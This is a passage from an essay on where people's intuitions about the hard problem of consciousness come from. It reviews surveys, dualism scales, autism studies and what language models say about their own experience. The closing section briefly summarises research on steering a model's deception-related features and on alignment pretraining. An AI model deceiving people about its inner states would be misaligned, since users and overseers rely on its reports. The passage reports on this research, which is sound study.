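Researchers could also run an experiment. They could randomly describe the brain to people either as particles that push and attract one another or as living cells that respond to one another, and then ask whether a complete account of the brain would explain why a burn hurts. If many more people said no after the particle description, that would suggest that mechanism contributes to the intuition. If the two groups answered alike, the result would be less informative, because most adults have learned at school that cells are made of particles.

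## Does training in philosophy create the intuitions?

Philosophy students today learn about the puzzle from assigned reading. The first eight readings in Frankish's textbook *Consciousness* are by Chalmers or Jackson and cover the hard problem, zombies and Mary, even though Frankish is an illusionist. This kind of teaching may explain why philosophers answered differently from laypeople in the robot study, but the gap could also have other causes.

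### Four explanations and one student

A philosophy course might create the intuition in students who would otherwise never have had it, or it might help them notice and put into words a reaction they already had. People who already have the intuition may also be more likely to choose philosophy, in which case teaching may have little to do with it. Or philosophers and laypeople may feel much the same about pain and the brain but interpret the survey questions differently. For instance, "possible" often has a wider sense in philosophy than in everyday speech.

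These explanations predict different things about a student who answers the same questions before and after a course:

| Explanation | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Training creates the intuition | Sees no puzzle, even after a careful explanation of the question | Sees a puzzle, and how strongly depends on what the lecturer taught |
| Training draws out a latent intuition | Does not raise the puzzle but recognises it after a short, neutral explanation | Raises it without help |
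| People with the intuition choose philosophy | Already sees the puzzle, unlike many students in other subjects | Changes little |
| Philosophers read the questions differently | Differs from philosophers on technical questions but not on plainly worded ones | Changes only on the technical questions |

It is hardest to tell whether teaching creates an intuition or draws out one that students already have, because even a short explanation of the problem teaches them something. If students react the same way to a dualist lecturer and a physicalist one, they probably had the intuition before the lecture. More than one explanation could also be true of the same class.

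### What do professional philosophers believe?

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a survey that 1,785 professional philosophers completed in 2020. Of the about 1,000 who answered a question on whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62.4% accepted or leaned towards "yes" and 29.8% "no". On zombies, 16.4% chose "inconceivable", 36.5% "conceivable but not possible" and 24.4% "metaphysically possible", while 22.5% gave some other answer.

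Three in ten professional philosophers deny that there is a hard problem, so training does not simply make people believe in it. This is weaker evidence about whether training creates the *intuition*, because some of those who deny the problem may still have the intuition.

Many of the philosophers who said there is a hard problem are not dualists. Of all respondents, 32.1% rejected physicalism about the mind, and another 15.9% neither accepted nor rejected it. Even if everyone in both groups thought there was a hard problem, roughly 14% of respondents must be physicalists who thought so too. The true figure is probably higher, because accepting dualism about consciousness was only moderately correlated with accepting the hard problem (0.37).

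If more study strengthened the intuition, specialists in philosophy of mind should be the most likely to have it. Bourget and Chalmers compared them with other philosophers, leaving out "other" answers. The specialists were more likely to find zombies inconceivable (27.1% against 19.6%) and slightly more likely to be physicalists (66.6% against 60.8%). Bourget and Chalmers do not report a significant difference on the hard problem. Philosophers of cognitive science, who work closely with psychology and neuroscience, were somewhat less likely than others to accept that there is a hard problem (a correlation of -0.17).

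These figures count against the idea that studying the mind steadily makes people more puzzled by it. However, specialists also study the best replies to the zombie argument. Bourget and Chalmers also warn that their data don't show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise. The second effect may be large in philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists accept theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It is hard to believe that graduate study converted most of those specialists.

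Among philosophers who took the survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share who thought zombies possible went from 20.2% to 21.7%, and the share who accepted physicalism went from 61.1% to 59.3%. Another eleven years in the profession therefore seem to have little effect on these views, although individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They were already established philosophers in 2009, so any effect of their first course would have come long before.

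The survey represents analytic training, which dominates English-speaking departments, better than other kinds. Only 23% of the philosophers invited took part, and 1,430 of those 1,785 described their tradition as analytic. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that their questions favour that tradition.

### Are philosophers' answers any steadier?

Training in philosophy doesn't always protect people from the effects of wording and order, which weakens one possible reason to trust philosophers more than laypeople. Bourget and Chalmers's survey asked philosophers about two moral cases, diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The share who would divert the trolley was 77.5% with the questions in one order and 89.2% in the other. Earlier experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman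 had also found such effects among professional philosophers.

Bourget and Chalmers looked for the same order effect between the questions on the hard problem and on physicalism, and found no significant one. That is mildly reassuring, but philosophers have usually settled their views on physicalism long before they take a survey. Changing the order of two familiar questions is also a much weaker test than changing the wording, for example from "zombie" to "duplicate".

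### Do scientists who study the mind agree?

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, questioned 166 consciousness researchers who had attended a specialist conference in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers. These are the percentages who answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes":

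| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does Mary learn something new about colour vision? | 89.6% |
| Would a full account of functions and behaviour leave something out? | 67.5% |
| Could there be a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness? | 67.3% |
| Are zombies possible? | 33.9% |

At least a third of the researchers must have given both answers in the two middle rows, that an account of functions would leave something out and that a complete biophysical explanation is possible. These answers are consistent for someone who believes that consciousness depends on the biology of neurons as well as on what neurons do. Francken and colleagues also admit that the question about functions was ambiguous, and that some people may have thought it was about whether consciousness has a use. The 67.5% is therefore an unreliable count of believers in the hard problem.

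Francken and colleagues interpret the researchers' answers to the zombie question as being about what is possible under the actual laws of physics. That is a much stronger claim than the one philosophers debate, so fewer people should accept it. Yet 33.9% of the researchers accepted it, while only 24.4% of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed accepted the weaker claim. The researchers may be more open to zombies, but some of them may have meant something looser by "possible".

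Students and research assistants answered these questions much like postdoctoral researchers and faculty. This suggests that a longer career in the field doesn't strengthen the intuition. But the junior researchers had already chosen to attend a conference on consciousness, so the comparison can't show what drew them there.

Neuroscientists in general are divided too. In *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026), 63.6% of 2,657 neuroscientists agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but 36.7% agreed that a human being is composed of a physical reality and a mental one that interact. Participants rated five such positions and agreed with about 2.19 of them on average, so many evidently did not hold a single worked-out theory. Only 1.39% of the people who received the invitation responded, and those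 interested in philosophy may have been the most likely to do so.

### What teachers and learners remember

Chalmers wrote in 2018 that it is easy to get ordinary people to express puzzlement about how brain processes could explain consciousness. In an earlier article, quoted in the blog post *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?*, he said that most people in his informal surveys thought there was more to explain than functions, "even at Tufts". This was a joking reference to Daniel Dennett, a leading critic of the hard problem, who taught there.

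The blogger, by contrast, did not understand Chalmers and Nagel when he first read them, because they pointed to something they took to be obvious and it wasn't obvious to him. He grasped the idea only after reading sceptics such as Dennett, who described it more explicitly. One reader replied that they had had the concept since elementary school, before they knew any philosophy. Another suggested that most people are easily led to see a hard problem, even if they don't already see one.

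That reader identified the main weakness of testimony from teachers. When a lecturer gets a class to feel the puzzle within an hour, the lecture may have created the intuition or drawn out one the students already had. The lecturer also sees only the students who enrolled, and mostly hears from those who speak up. The blogger also wonders how many people who seem to recognize the hard problem are really thinking of the easy problems, such as how a brain could remember or pay attention.

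Learners' memories are also imperfect evidence, because people who have understood an idea for years may find it hard to recall what it was like not to. Students can also repeat a claim before they understand it. *My intellectual journey to (dis)solve the hard problem of consciousness* describes its author hearing in high school that consciousness was mysterious, and repeating this before understanding why. On a questionnaire, that pupil would have looked like someone with a problem intuition.

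### Can a research field keep its own puzzle alive?

After their formal training, researchers continue to learn from colleagues which questions matter. Lau and Michel, in *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness*, argue that the institutions of consciousness science help to sustain the sense of a hard problem. In their view, to judge that consciousness is hard to explain, people must not only be conscious but also have an idea of what an explanation would look like and a candidate explanation. If the candidate is poor, the task will seem hopeless, just as electricity would seem inexplicable to someone who tried to explain it with Thales's theory that everything is made of water.

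Lau and Michel think the field has produced poor candidates because of a vicious cycle:

1. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists treated consciousness as taboo, so it attracted famous scientists whose careers were already safe.
2. These "gurus" proposed grand theories that were difficult to test. John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on nerve cells, came to suggest that the mind acts on the brain in a way analogous to a quantum probability field.
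3. Admirers, often from other fields, supported the gurus and gained status in return. Lau and Michel's example is Eccles's partnership with the philosopher Karl Popper.
4. Peer review weakened, journalists promoted the boldest claims, and public funding stayed low.
5. Careful scientists kept away, which left the topic to the next gurus.

They would rather researchers answered smaller questions, such as why people fail to notice an image when another quickly follows it. They point out that the mystery of life faded as biologists explained heredity and other processes one at a time, without finding a single theory that solved it.

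The cycle could explain why some researchers aim for one grand solution and despair when they don't find it, but it doesn't explain well where the puzzle came from. Tyndall and du Bois-Reymond stated the puzzle in the nineteenth century, before the taboo Lau and Michel describe, and laypeople who doubt that the brain explains pain have mostly never heard of Eccles. Speculation like his also doesn't seem to dominate the field today. In Francken and colleagues' survey, only 14.3% of researchers considered quantum theories of consciousness promising, compared with 58.0% for global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

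Lau and Michel don't claim that social factors are enough to explain the meta-problem, and they call for research to find out. Their account predicts that people who know better candidate explanations should find consciousness less mysterious. Philosophers of cognitive science are less likely to accept the hard problem, which fits this prediction, but that could also be because people who never felt the puzzle are drawn to the specialism.

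### What would a fair test look like?

The NEH Summer Institute's *Philosophy by Democracy*, one of two polls that come close to measuring the effect of teaching, reports a vote held at the end of a summer programme on consciousness. The 28 voters included Chalmers. Of the 27 who answered, 26 said that there is a deep explanatory gap between physical processes and consciousness. They disagreed about what it means. Ten denied that the gap is metaphysical, and four thought it could be closed in principle. Because the vote was held at the end, it can't show whether the participants already held these opinions when they arrived.

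The other poll measured opinions both before and after a debate. Navarro-Peña and colleagues describe a survey of about 600 people at a Brazilian psychiatry congress in 2014, who leaned towards reducing the mind to the brain but did so less after hearing the debate. So a single event can shift what professionals say. But opinions given right after a debate may depend heavily on the last persuasive speaker, and someone can stop reducing the mind to the brain without sensing an explanatory gap.

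Researchers could separate the four explanations by using a philosophy of mind course that has more applicants than places. They would test all the applicants, along with students who had not applied, and then fill the places by lottery. A difference between applicants and non-applicants at the start would be evidence that people with the intuition choose philosophy. Retesting the applicants who lost the lottery would show how much students change without the course.

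The comparison with applicants who lost the lottery matters because taking the test makes people think about the question, which can change their answers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of applicants see an explanatory gap at the start. If that figure rises to 60% among those who take the course and 55% among those who lost the lottery, the course accounts for only five of the 20 percentage points.

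Researchers should ask the questions in both technical and plain wording, and give half the students a short, neutral explanation before their first test. If the explanation alone produced most of the change that the course did, students probably already had something close to the intuition. The researchers should also randomly assign some classes to read Chalmers and Jackson first and others to start with physicalist replies. Someone other than the lecturer should collect the answers anonymously, and collect them again a year later, when students no longer have a reason to write what they think will get a good grade.

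## Which people are most inclined to find consciousness mysterious?

Philosophers with similar training disagree about whether there is a hard problem, so training can't be the only reason people differ. Psychologists have looked for other influences by testing which traits and beliefs correlate with people's views about the mind. Most of their questionnaires measure dualism, and many of the questions are about souls.

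### What do dualism questionnaires ask?

In 1989 the psychologist Keith Stanovich published a Dualism Scale, which researchers still use and adapt. People rate how far they agree with each of its 27 statements, and their answers give a single score. Forstmann and Burgmer review this scale and later ones in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*. They criticize many of Stanovich's statements, such as "Minds are inside brains but are not the same as brains", for mixing several philosophical positions. Both a believer in souls and a physicalist who thinks the mind is something the brain does could agree with that statement.

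Later researchers wrote shorter or more specific questionnaires. Demertzi and colleagues used only four statements in 2009, and Nadelhoffer and colleagues included five in their Free Will Inventory in 2014. In *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* (2013), Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen simplified Stanovich's scale and added statements for other views. Forstmann and Burgmer's scale, published online in December 2025, has three statements for each of eight views.

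| Questionnaire | Sample statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanovich | "The mind is not part of the brain but it affects the brain" | A separate mind |
| Demertzi and colleagues | "Some spiritual part of us survives after death" | Souls |
| Riekki and colleagues | "The mind is a physiological state of the brain" | Whether mind and brain are identical |
| Free Will Inventory | "The human mind cannot simply be reduced to the brain" | Whether the brain accounts for the mind |
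| Forstmann and Burgmer | "all physical things have some degree of consciousness" | Which things have experience |

None of these statements is about why brain activity feels like anything. Some items on Stanovich's scale come closer, such as a comparison between pain and the firing of nerve fibres, and claims about what science can understand. But the scale's single score combines answers to these items with answers about whether the mind is a separate thing.

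The closest to a problem intuition among Forstmann and Burgmer's eight views is that "mental states depend on physical states but cannot be reduced to them". Their 1,074 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom, rated this view 4.33 out of 7 on average. They gave lower ratings to substance dualism (3.67) and to the view that the mind is nothing but the brain (3.45). The most popular view was that mind and body affect each other (5.00), but people could agree with that from everyday experience, such as getting a headache from worrying.

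Probably not everyone understood the statements about reduction. Among the 206 students in the first sample, those who agreed more that the mind reduces to the brain also tended to agree slightly more that it does not (a correlation of .20). In the second sample, of 283 adults, the correlation was -.11, which is still very weak for two views that contradict each other.

### Religion, telepathy and stars that live in the sky

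Riekki and colleagues surveyed 850 Finnish volunteers and distinguished three views. Dualists think "the mind is immaterial and it works with the brain to generate our behavior". Emergentists think the mind is based on brain activity but "is more than only the activity of the brain". Monists think the mind is a state of the brain. On a scale from 1 to 5, emergentism had the highest average score (3.34), followed by monism (3.09) and dualism (2.61).

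The participants also answered questions about religion, about what the dead can still do, and about paranormal claims such as telepathy and astrology. Finally, they judged whether sentences such as "Stars live in the sky" are literally true or only metaphors. Riekki and colleagues counted a "literally true" answer as an ontological confusion, meaning that the person had given one basic kind of thing the properties of another. These are the correlations with each view of the mind:

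| Predictor | Dualism | Emergentism | Monism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | .70 | .17 | -.33 |
| Ontological confusions | .54 | .06 | -.14 |
| Religiosity | .51 | .18 | -.37 |
| Afterlife belief | .50 | .15 | -.32 |

The emergentism column is the most relevant to the hard problem, because the view that the mind depends on the brain but is more than its activity is closer to Chalmers's than the view that minds can exist without brains. Religiosity accounts for about 26% of the variation in dualism but only 3% of the variation in emergentism. Even emergentism is an imperfect measure of whether someone finds consciousness mysterious, because a person can think that a mind is more than brain activity, as a traffic jam is more than a car, and find nothing mysterious about it.

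Some of the strong correlations arise partly because the questionnaires contain overlapping questions. One of Forstmann and Burgmer's three statements for substance dualism is that the mind can survive the death of the body, so their dualism score would be expected to rise with belief in an afterlife. Among 246 adults, the score correlated at .49 with belief in an afterlife with God and .61 with belief in one where the soul joins the universe. Its correlations with private religiosity, such as prayer, were lower (.38 and .41 in two other samples).

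However, Stanovich found no correlation between religiosity and dualism among American undergraduates. The dualists were more likely to believe in extrasensory perception, and this link was stronger among the less religious students.

Riekki and colleagues think that ontological confusion explains why dualism, religion and paranormal belief go together. They point out that everyone can tell a car from a thought about a car, but not everyone is a dualist. In their view, some people are more inclined than others to treat mental things as if they were independent objects, which makes it easy to believe in souls and telepathy. They found the same pattern when 73 people had to judge the sentences within four seconds. The correlations in that study were very high (.75 to .80), but the researchers accept that recruiting through esoteric bookshops and a sceptics' association probably inflated them.

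"Confusion" may also be the wrong word for some of the answers. One of the sentences was "Force can sense a human being". A person who calls this literally true may be stating a spiritual belief. If so, the correlation shows only that people with one spiritual belief tend to have others.

### Intuition, education and personality

In Forstmann and Burgmer's sample of 246, people who trust their first impressions were somewhat more dualist (a correlation of .29), but enjoyment of complex problems was not notably related to dualism or physicalism. This only partly matches the pair's earlier paper, *A free will needs a free mind* (2018), in which dualism went with intuitive thinking and physicalism with analytic thinking. Performance on Díaz's trick questions, which test whether people check their first answer, did not predict problem intuitions.

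The evidence on education is thin. Riekki and colleagues report that in Demertzi's surveys, a majority of undergraduates but only a little over a third of healthcare workers considered the mind and the brain separate. Medical training might explain the difference, but the healthcare workers were presumably also older, and they had chosen a career that deals with bodies. Training doesn't remove the belief in a separate mind from everyone, since many of the neuroscientists surveyed by Navarro-Peña and colleagues hold it.

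Personality matters even less. Forstmann and Burgmer found that people who are open to new experiences were slightly more dualist (a correlation of .16), and that emotionally stable people were slightly more inclined to think that the mind is only the brain (.18). Each correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation. In this sample, they single out no links with the view closest to a problem intuition, which is that mental states depend on physical ones but can't be reduced to them.

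Díaz asked participants about inward thinking and did not find that people who pay close attention to their own feelings are more puzzled by them. Forstmann and Burgmer asked two of their samples about introspection or awareness of bodily signals, but for a separate project, and they do not report how the answers related to views of the mind. Mental imagery would also be worth testing, because people who can picture a vivid red at will have an example of experience with no red object in sight, which people who never have mental images lack.

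Unusual experiences may have more effect than stable traits. *The psychology of philosophy*, a study of professional philosophers, found that those who had had a transformative or self-transcendent experience were more likely to accept theism and idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* describes two studies by Timmermann and colleagues, one of them part of a placebo-controlled trial, in which people moved away from physicalism after taking psychedelics. Because these studies followed the same people over time, they are much better evidence of a cause than a single comparison of different people. But people who move from physicalism to idealism may find consciousness less puzzling than before, because they no longer have to explain how matter produces experience.

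### Are autistic people less dualist?

Bering explains afterlife beliefs through theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel. In a commentary, Flusberg and Tager-Flusberg (2006) asked whether people with autism can believe in life after death, since psychologists widely accepted that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind. If belief in souls depends on that ability, autistic people should be less inclined to hold it.

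Berent's theory that dualism arises from a clash between intuitive physics and theory of mind leads to the same prediction. In *Why Do People Believe in Ghost Stories?* (Nautilus), she suggests that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on reasoning to understand what others think. If so, they should feel less of a clash and have less reason to think of beliefs as non-physical.

Berent's 2022 study supported the prediction, since autistic participants gave less dualist answers than non-autistic participants about both the body replica and the afterlife. She also reports that dualism rose with sensitivity to other people's mental states, but accepts that comparing the two groups can't establish the cause.

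A more recent study looks like a partial replication. Berent, Boccagno and Hooley (2026), in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, gave the same tasks to 99 young adults, 47 of whom had a history of self-injury. They excluded autistic people but measured autistic traits with a questionnaire and split the sample in half by score. The higher-scoring half gave more physicalist answers about thoughts, expecting them to go with the body. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .045), and the researchers call the study exploratory.

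The breakdown by group makes the result look weaker still. Berent and colleagues measured physicalism by how much more often people said that a trait would appear in the replica than in the afterlife. Among participants who had never injured themselves, the average of this measure over all traits was almost the same for people with higher and lower autistic traits (0.97 and 0.94). The biggest difference was among those with a milder history of self-injury (0.86 and 0.07), but the 0.07 comes from nine people.

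Some researchers also reject the premise that autistic people are poor at theory of mind. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, questions whether the standard tests measure theory of mind and asks what result could count against the claim of a deficit. Green et al.'s (2024) preregistered study, *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults*, suggests that autistic adults may think about others' beliefs slightly differently, in a way tied more closely to their own experience and knowledge. *Preserved spontaneous mentalizing amid reduced intersubject variability in autism* compared 52 autistic adults with 52 others watching a short animated film and, as its title indicates, found that spontaneous mind-reading was intact.

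If these critics are right, the 2022 difference needs another explanation. Autistic participants may have followed the instructions more literally. In Berent's task, the replica preserves every aspect of the body and brain, so anyone who knows that thoughts depend on the brain and reasons strictly from that should say the replica will have the thoughts too. Following the instructions literally wouldn't explain the autistic participants' answers about the afterlife, so Berent's account still has some advantage.

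Forstmann and Burgmer's students who said they were good at understanding other people's emotions were less likely to think that the mind is only the brain (a correlation of -.20). This hints that mind-reading is related to something closer to the hard problem. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that mind-reading may have more to do with rejecting the idea that the mind is only the brain than with believing in a separate mind. But the correlation is small, more than three-quarters of the students were women, and people are not always good judges of their own empathy.

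### Experiments on adults' beliefs

Berent and Sansiveri cite research by Forstmann and Burgmer, among others, showing that exposing people to an idea before a task (priming) affects how dualist their judgments are. They add that both the priming and the questions relied on explicit statements, so participants may have repeated what they had just read without changing how they ordinarily think. Berent also describes the effects of priming people towards physicalism as temporary.

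Forstmann and Burgmer (2021), in *The Cartesian Folk Theater*, came closer to the hard problem by asking about consciousness instead of souls. The title comes from Daniel Dennett's image of a theatre for the idea that everything the brain processes comes together in one place, where consciousness happens. In studies with 2,057 people in total, participants marked on a computer where in the brain various things occur. They put consciousness in a single, confined area at the front. They marked a smaller area for the conscious experience of a sight or sound than for the analysis of it, and they thought that consciousness happens partly after the analysis has finished.

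These participants distinguished processing information from experiencing it, which nobody did when Graziano and Christian asked people to define consciousness. The questions may have encouraged this, since a person asked to mark "analysis" and "experience" separately will probably assume they differ. Participants also placed both processing and experience in the brain. Someone who thinks of experience as the last stage of brain activity might wonder how that stage differs from the others, or might assume neuroscientists will find it. Knowledge of the brain did not affect the answers, and most participants said they had relied on intuition.

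### Does religion teach dualism or build on it?

A cultural account predicts the link between religion and dualism, because children who hear about souls every week should be more likely to believe in them. But the link would also exist if people were born with a tendency to separate minds from bodies and those with the strongest tendency found religion most convincing. Riekki and colleagues prefer a version of this second explanation, in which confusions lead to dualism and dualism leads to religion. Their statistics are consistent with that order, but they collected all the answers at one time and acknowledge that such data can't settle what causes what. Both explanations also fit Metzgar and colleagues' finding that believers in an immortal soul give less physical accounts of consciousness.

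Researchers could test these two explanations by following people who join or leave a religion. If religion teaches dualism, converts should become more dualist after joining, and people who leave should slowly become less so. If religion builds on an existing tendency, future converts should already be more dualist than their neighbours.

Even that would not show whether the tendency is universal. Correlations only reflect differences between people, so if everyone were equally puzzled about why burns hurt, comparing believers with atheists would not reveal it. Religion might also predict how firmly adults believe in souls even if the underlying tendency came from somewhere else, just as differences in diet help predict which children will be tall but don't explain why children grow.

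## What do shared or unshared intuitions imply about minds and AI systems?

Suppose researchers found that nearly everyone in every society thinks no account of the brain could explain why a burn hurts. Many people would conclude that this judgment comes from how human minds work. Societies differ in religion, language and schooling, so a judgment found in all of them should come from something they have in common, and the brain is the obvious candidate.

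But people can also share a belief because they had similar experiences or teachers, not just similar brains. For most of history, nearly everyone thought the sun itself was moving because they saw it cross the sky. They didn't need an innate theory of astronomy to think so. Children almost everywhere learn that a week has seven days, although nothing in the brain divides time into sevens.

Both explanations could apply to hard-problem intuitions. Everyone can examine their own pains, so if physics can't explain pain, people in unconnected societies might notice this independently. Films, schools and religions have also spread similar ideas about minds and souls across much of the world.

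If some people lack an intuition, it is just as risky to conclude that it isn't innate. As Chalmers allows, culture or theory may overwhelm a shared basis for the intuition. Similarly, sword swallowers train themselves to suppress the gag reflex, even though it is innate.

### How far should a survey result move someone?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a finding should change someone's mind. It depends on how strongly each account predicted the finding. Suppose a large, well-designed survey asks adults with no philosophical training in many countries about the explanatory gap. All the probabilities below are invented. They say how likely each result would be if the intuition were innate, cultural or a product of philosophical training:

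| Result of the survey | If innate | If cultural | If from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone has the intuition | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| It is widespread but not universal | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| It is uncommon | 10% | 55% | 89% |

Someone who starts out undecided gives each account a probability of one in three. The survey then finds that the intuition is widespread but not universal. To update, the person multiplies each starting probability by the figure in the middle row and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The innate account rises from 33% to 50%, the cultural account rises to 40%, and the training account falls to 10%.

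So this result is strong evidence against the training account but barely helps decide between the other two. If nearly everyone had turned out to have the intuition, the probability of the innate account would have risen to 87%. The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who started at 20% innate, 60% cultural and 20% training would still think culture the most likely source, at about 67%, with the innate account at about 28%.

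A second finding, about where people differ, could matter more than the overall figure. Suppose the share with the intuition is almost the same in ten societies that have had little contact with one another. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that this result had a 60% chance if the intuition is innate and a 10% chance if it comes from either culture or training. The undecided person's probability for the innate account would then rise from 50% to about 86%, with 11% for culture and 3% for training.

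Actual studies should change people's views much less than this. Nobody has done such a survey, and Díaz's results changed sharply when he rewrote his story. If wording alone can make an intuition look widespread, then finding that it looks widespread is weaker evidence for any account. The table also leaves out mixed accounts, such as one in which training strengthens a faint innate reaction, which would predict the result in the middle row very well.

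### People who feel no puzzle

Many explanations of problem intuitions start with how a brain represents itself. Chalmers argues that any intelligent system needs an internal model of its own states. A system that judges it is in danger, for example, benefits from representing that judgment. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory explains the sense of being conscious as the brain's model of its own attention. If every brain needs such a model, a common intuition would be unsurprising. But people who have thought about the hard problem and feel no puzzle presumably have the same kind of model. Irvine raised this difficulty for innate accounts.

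Self-models alone can't explain hard-problem intuitions. As Chalmers points out, people represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, without finding them mysterious in the way pain seems to be. Nor is it enough that people recognise their pains directly, because they can recognise a certain kind of cactus directly without finding it mysterious. Something more specific must produce the intuitions, and it may vary from person to person.

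Irvine argues that variation is a particular problem for realists, who think that experience exists and has many of the special features it seems to have. Unlike illusionists, realists want to say that people judge experience to be special *because* it is special. The most direct way to support this claim is to say that experience is part of the process that produces the judgment. But then everyone who has experiences has some of the core processes that produce the intuition, and it is hard to explain why some people lack it. Realists could attribute the intuition to something more variable, such as styles of thinking, but then experience would explain less of what people say about it.

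Irvine says her argument is far from decisive, and she allows that experience might contribute to the intuition without guaranteeing it. Realists can reasonably give this reply. The Andromeda galaxy, for example, is visible to the naked eye and causes every sighting of it, yet most people who look up never notice it. But realists who give this reply should be able to say what the people who notice the puzzle do differently. Inward thinking is one possible answer, but it did not predict the intuition in Díaz's study.

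Chalmers defines problem intuitions as dispositions, which suggests another answer to Irvine. People who have never considered the question may have the intuition in the way that a sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in tea. This answer works less well for philosophers who have spent years on the Mary and zombie thought experiments and still feel no such intuition, since a cube that doesn't dissolve in hot tea isn't soluble. Chalmers can say that other considerations outweigh their intuition, but he needs independent evidence that they have it.

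White, in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that explaining the intuitions will reveal what experience is. He argues that three rival views can each explain why someone reports a hard problem:

- Dualists can say that non-physical experiences help to cause the report.
- Physicalists who believe in experience can say that it is a brain state, which introspection wrongly presents as non-physical.
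- People who deny that experience exists can say that introspection presents something that isn't there.

White thinks nobody can tell which explanation is right for a particular person without first deciding which view of experience is right. This may be even harder with beings physically unlike humans, such as extraterrestrials or future AI systems. A dualist could consistently hold that experience helps produce human reports but plays no part in a machine's.

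White's argument limits what the intuitions can show about experience, but researchers can still find out where the intuitions come from. Dualists and physicalists can agree on whether a child needs teaching to find pain puzzling. Irvine's argument also still holds, because one theory can need more extra assumptions than another to accommodate the same reports.

### What should an AI system find puzzling?

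The possible origins of the intuition lead to different predictions about AI, but only for systems that have not learned about experience from people:

| Source of the intuition | AI trained on ordinary human writing | AI kept from human talk about experience |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling in general | Can express the intuition | Should develop it, given the right kind of self-model |
| Human social cognition | Can express the intuition | Need not develop it |
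| Culture | Can express the intuition | Should not develop it |
| Philosophical training | Can express it if the writing includes philosophy | Should not develop it |

Chalmers made a strong version of the first prediction in 1987, when he argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about consciousness. For example, a robot might have a camera and a program that monitors the robot's own states, but the program might receive only the label "red" and no information about wavelengths or pixels. If someone asked the robot how it knew that a tomato was red, it could answer only that the tomato looked red. It might come to treat "looking red" as a simple quality that has nothing to do with its circuits. If the program could read the pixel values, the robot could give a more detailed answer.

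The first robot might also answer "I don't know" and lose interest, as people do with the cactus. So the prediction is only that some kinds of self-model will make a machine puzzled, and a theory has to specify which kind before anyone can test it by building such a machine.

Wilterson and Graziano have built part of such a system. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes how they gave an artificial agent the task of controlling its visual attention and compared its performance with and without a model of that attention. This tested whether the model helps with control. It did not test anything subjective. An experiment on the meta-problem would also have to check whether the agent came to describe its attention as non-physical.

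If the intuition comes from human social cognition, a machine could model itself very well and never have it. In Berent's theory, for example, the intuition depends on understanding other minds, which a system that solved engineering problems by itself would not need to do. A system that learned to cooperate with many other agents might need to, so this account doesn't rule out machines that develop the intuition on their own.

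### Why chatbots can't settle the question

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which includes philosophers' arguments about zombies, first-person novels and complaints about headaches. A model that does this well can produce a sentence such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", regardless of where the human intuition comes from or what the model is like inside. The predictions in the middle column of the table are therefore nearly the same in every row.

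Training text about a subject can also affect a model's behaviour, not just its vocabulary. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic positive stories about AI to a model's training text made it choose misaligned answers less often on multiple-choice questions, and that the effect lasted through later training. Writing about conscious machines could similarly shape how models describe themselves.

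Developers then train the models further, which can change the answers again. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* (Weiss, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which language models strongly endorsed the statement "I am phenomenally conscious". At the time, developers did not yet routinely train assistants to deny having inner states. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) reports that models of many sizes consistently denied being sentient when asked more than a hundred questions about consciousness. Classifiers meant to detect a model's underlying beliefs from its internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

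Training a model to deny its own consciousness can also change its statements about other minds. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) reports that such safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to animals and natural objects or to express spiritual beliefs. Altering the models' internal activity reversed these effects. A survey of chatbots would therefore partly measure their developers' training choices.

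What models say about their own experience also depends on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues (2025) told models to keep attending to their own processing but did not mention consciousness. Models from three families then tended to describe experiences. Gemini 2.0 Flash described "a faint hum of cognitive activity", but denied having any subjective experience when given a different prompt.

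Weiss reports that Berg and colleagues also adjusted features related to deception in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model claimed experience in 16% of its responses when they strengthened these features and in 96% when they suppressed them. This counts against the idea that the model was simply telling users what they wanted to hear. But Weiss notes that suppressing deception may just bring out a tendency to claim consciousness that the model learned from human writing.

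Even if these models' reports were sincere, they would not express hard-problem intuitions, because mentioning a faint hum is different from saying that it is hard to explain.

It is also unclear whether current models observe their own states well enough to test the self-modelling account. Researchers can test this by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and seeing whether the model reports it. Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and calls the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could account for much of what looks like introspection, though he could not examine the leading companies' models directly. If language models can't introspect, their failure to find consciousness puzzling without being taught to would be weak evidence about what introspection does in people.

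### A machine that has never heard of consciousness

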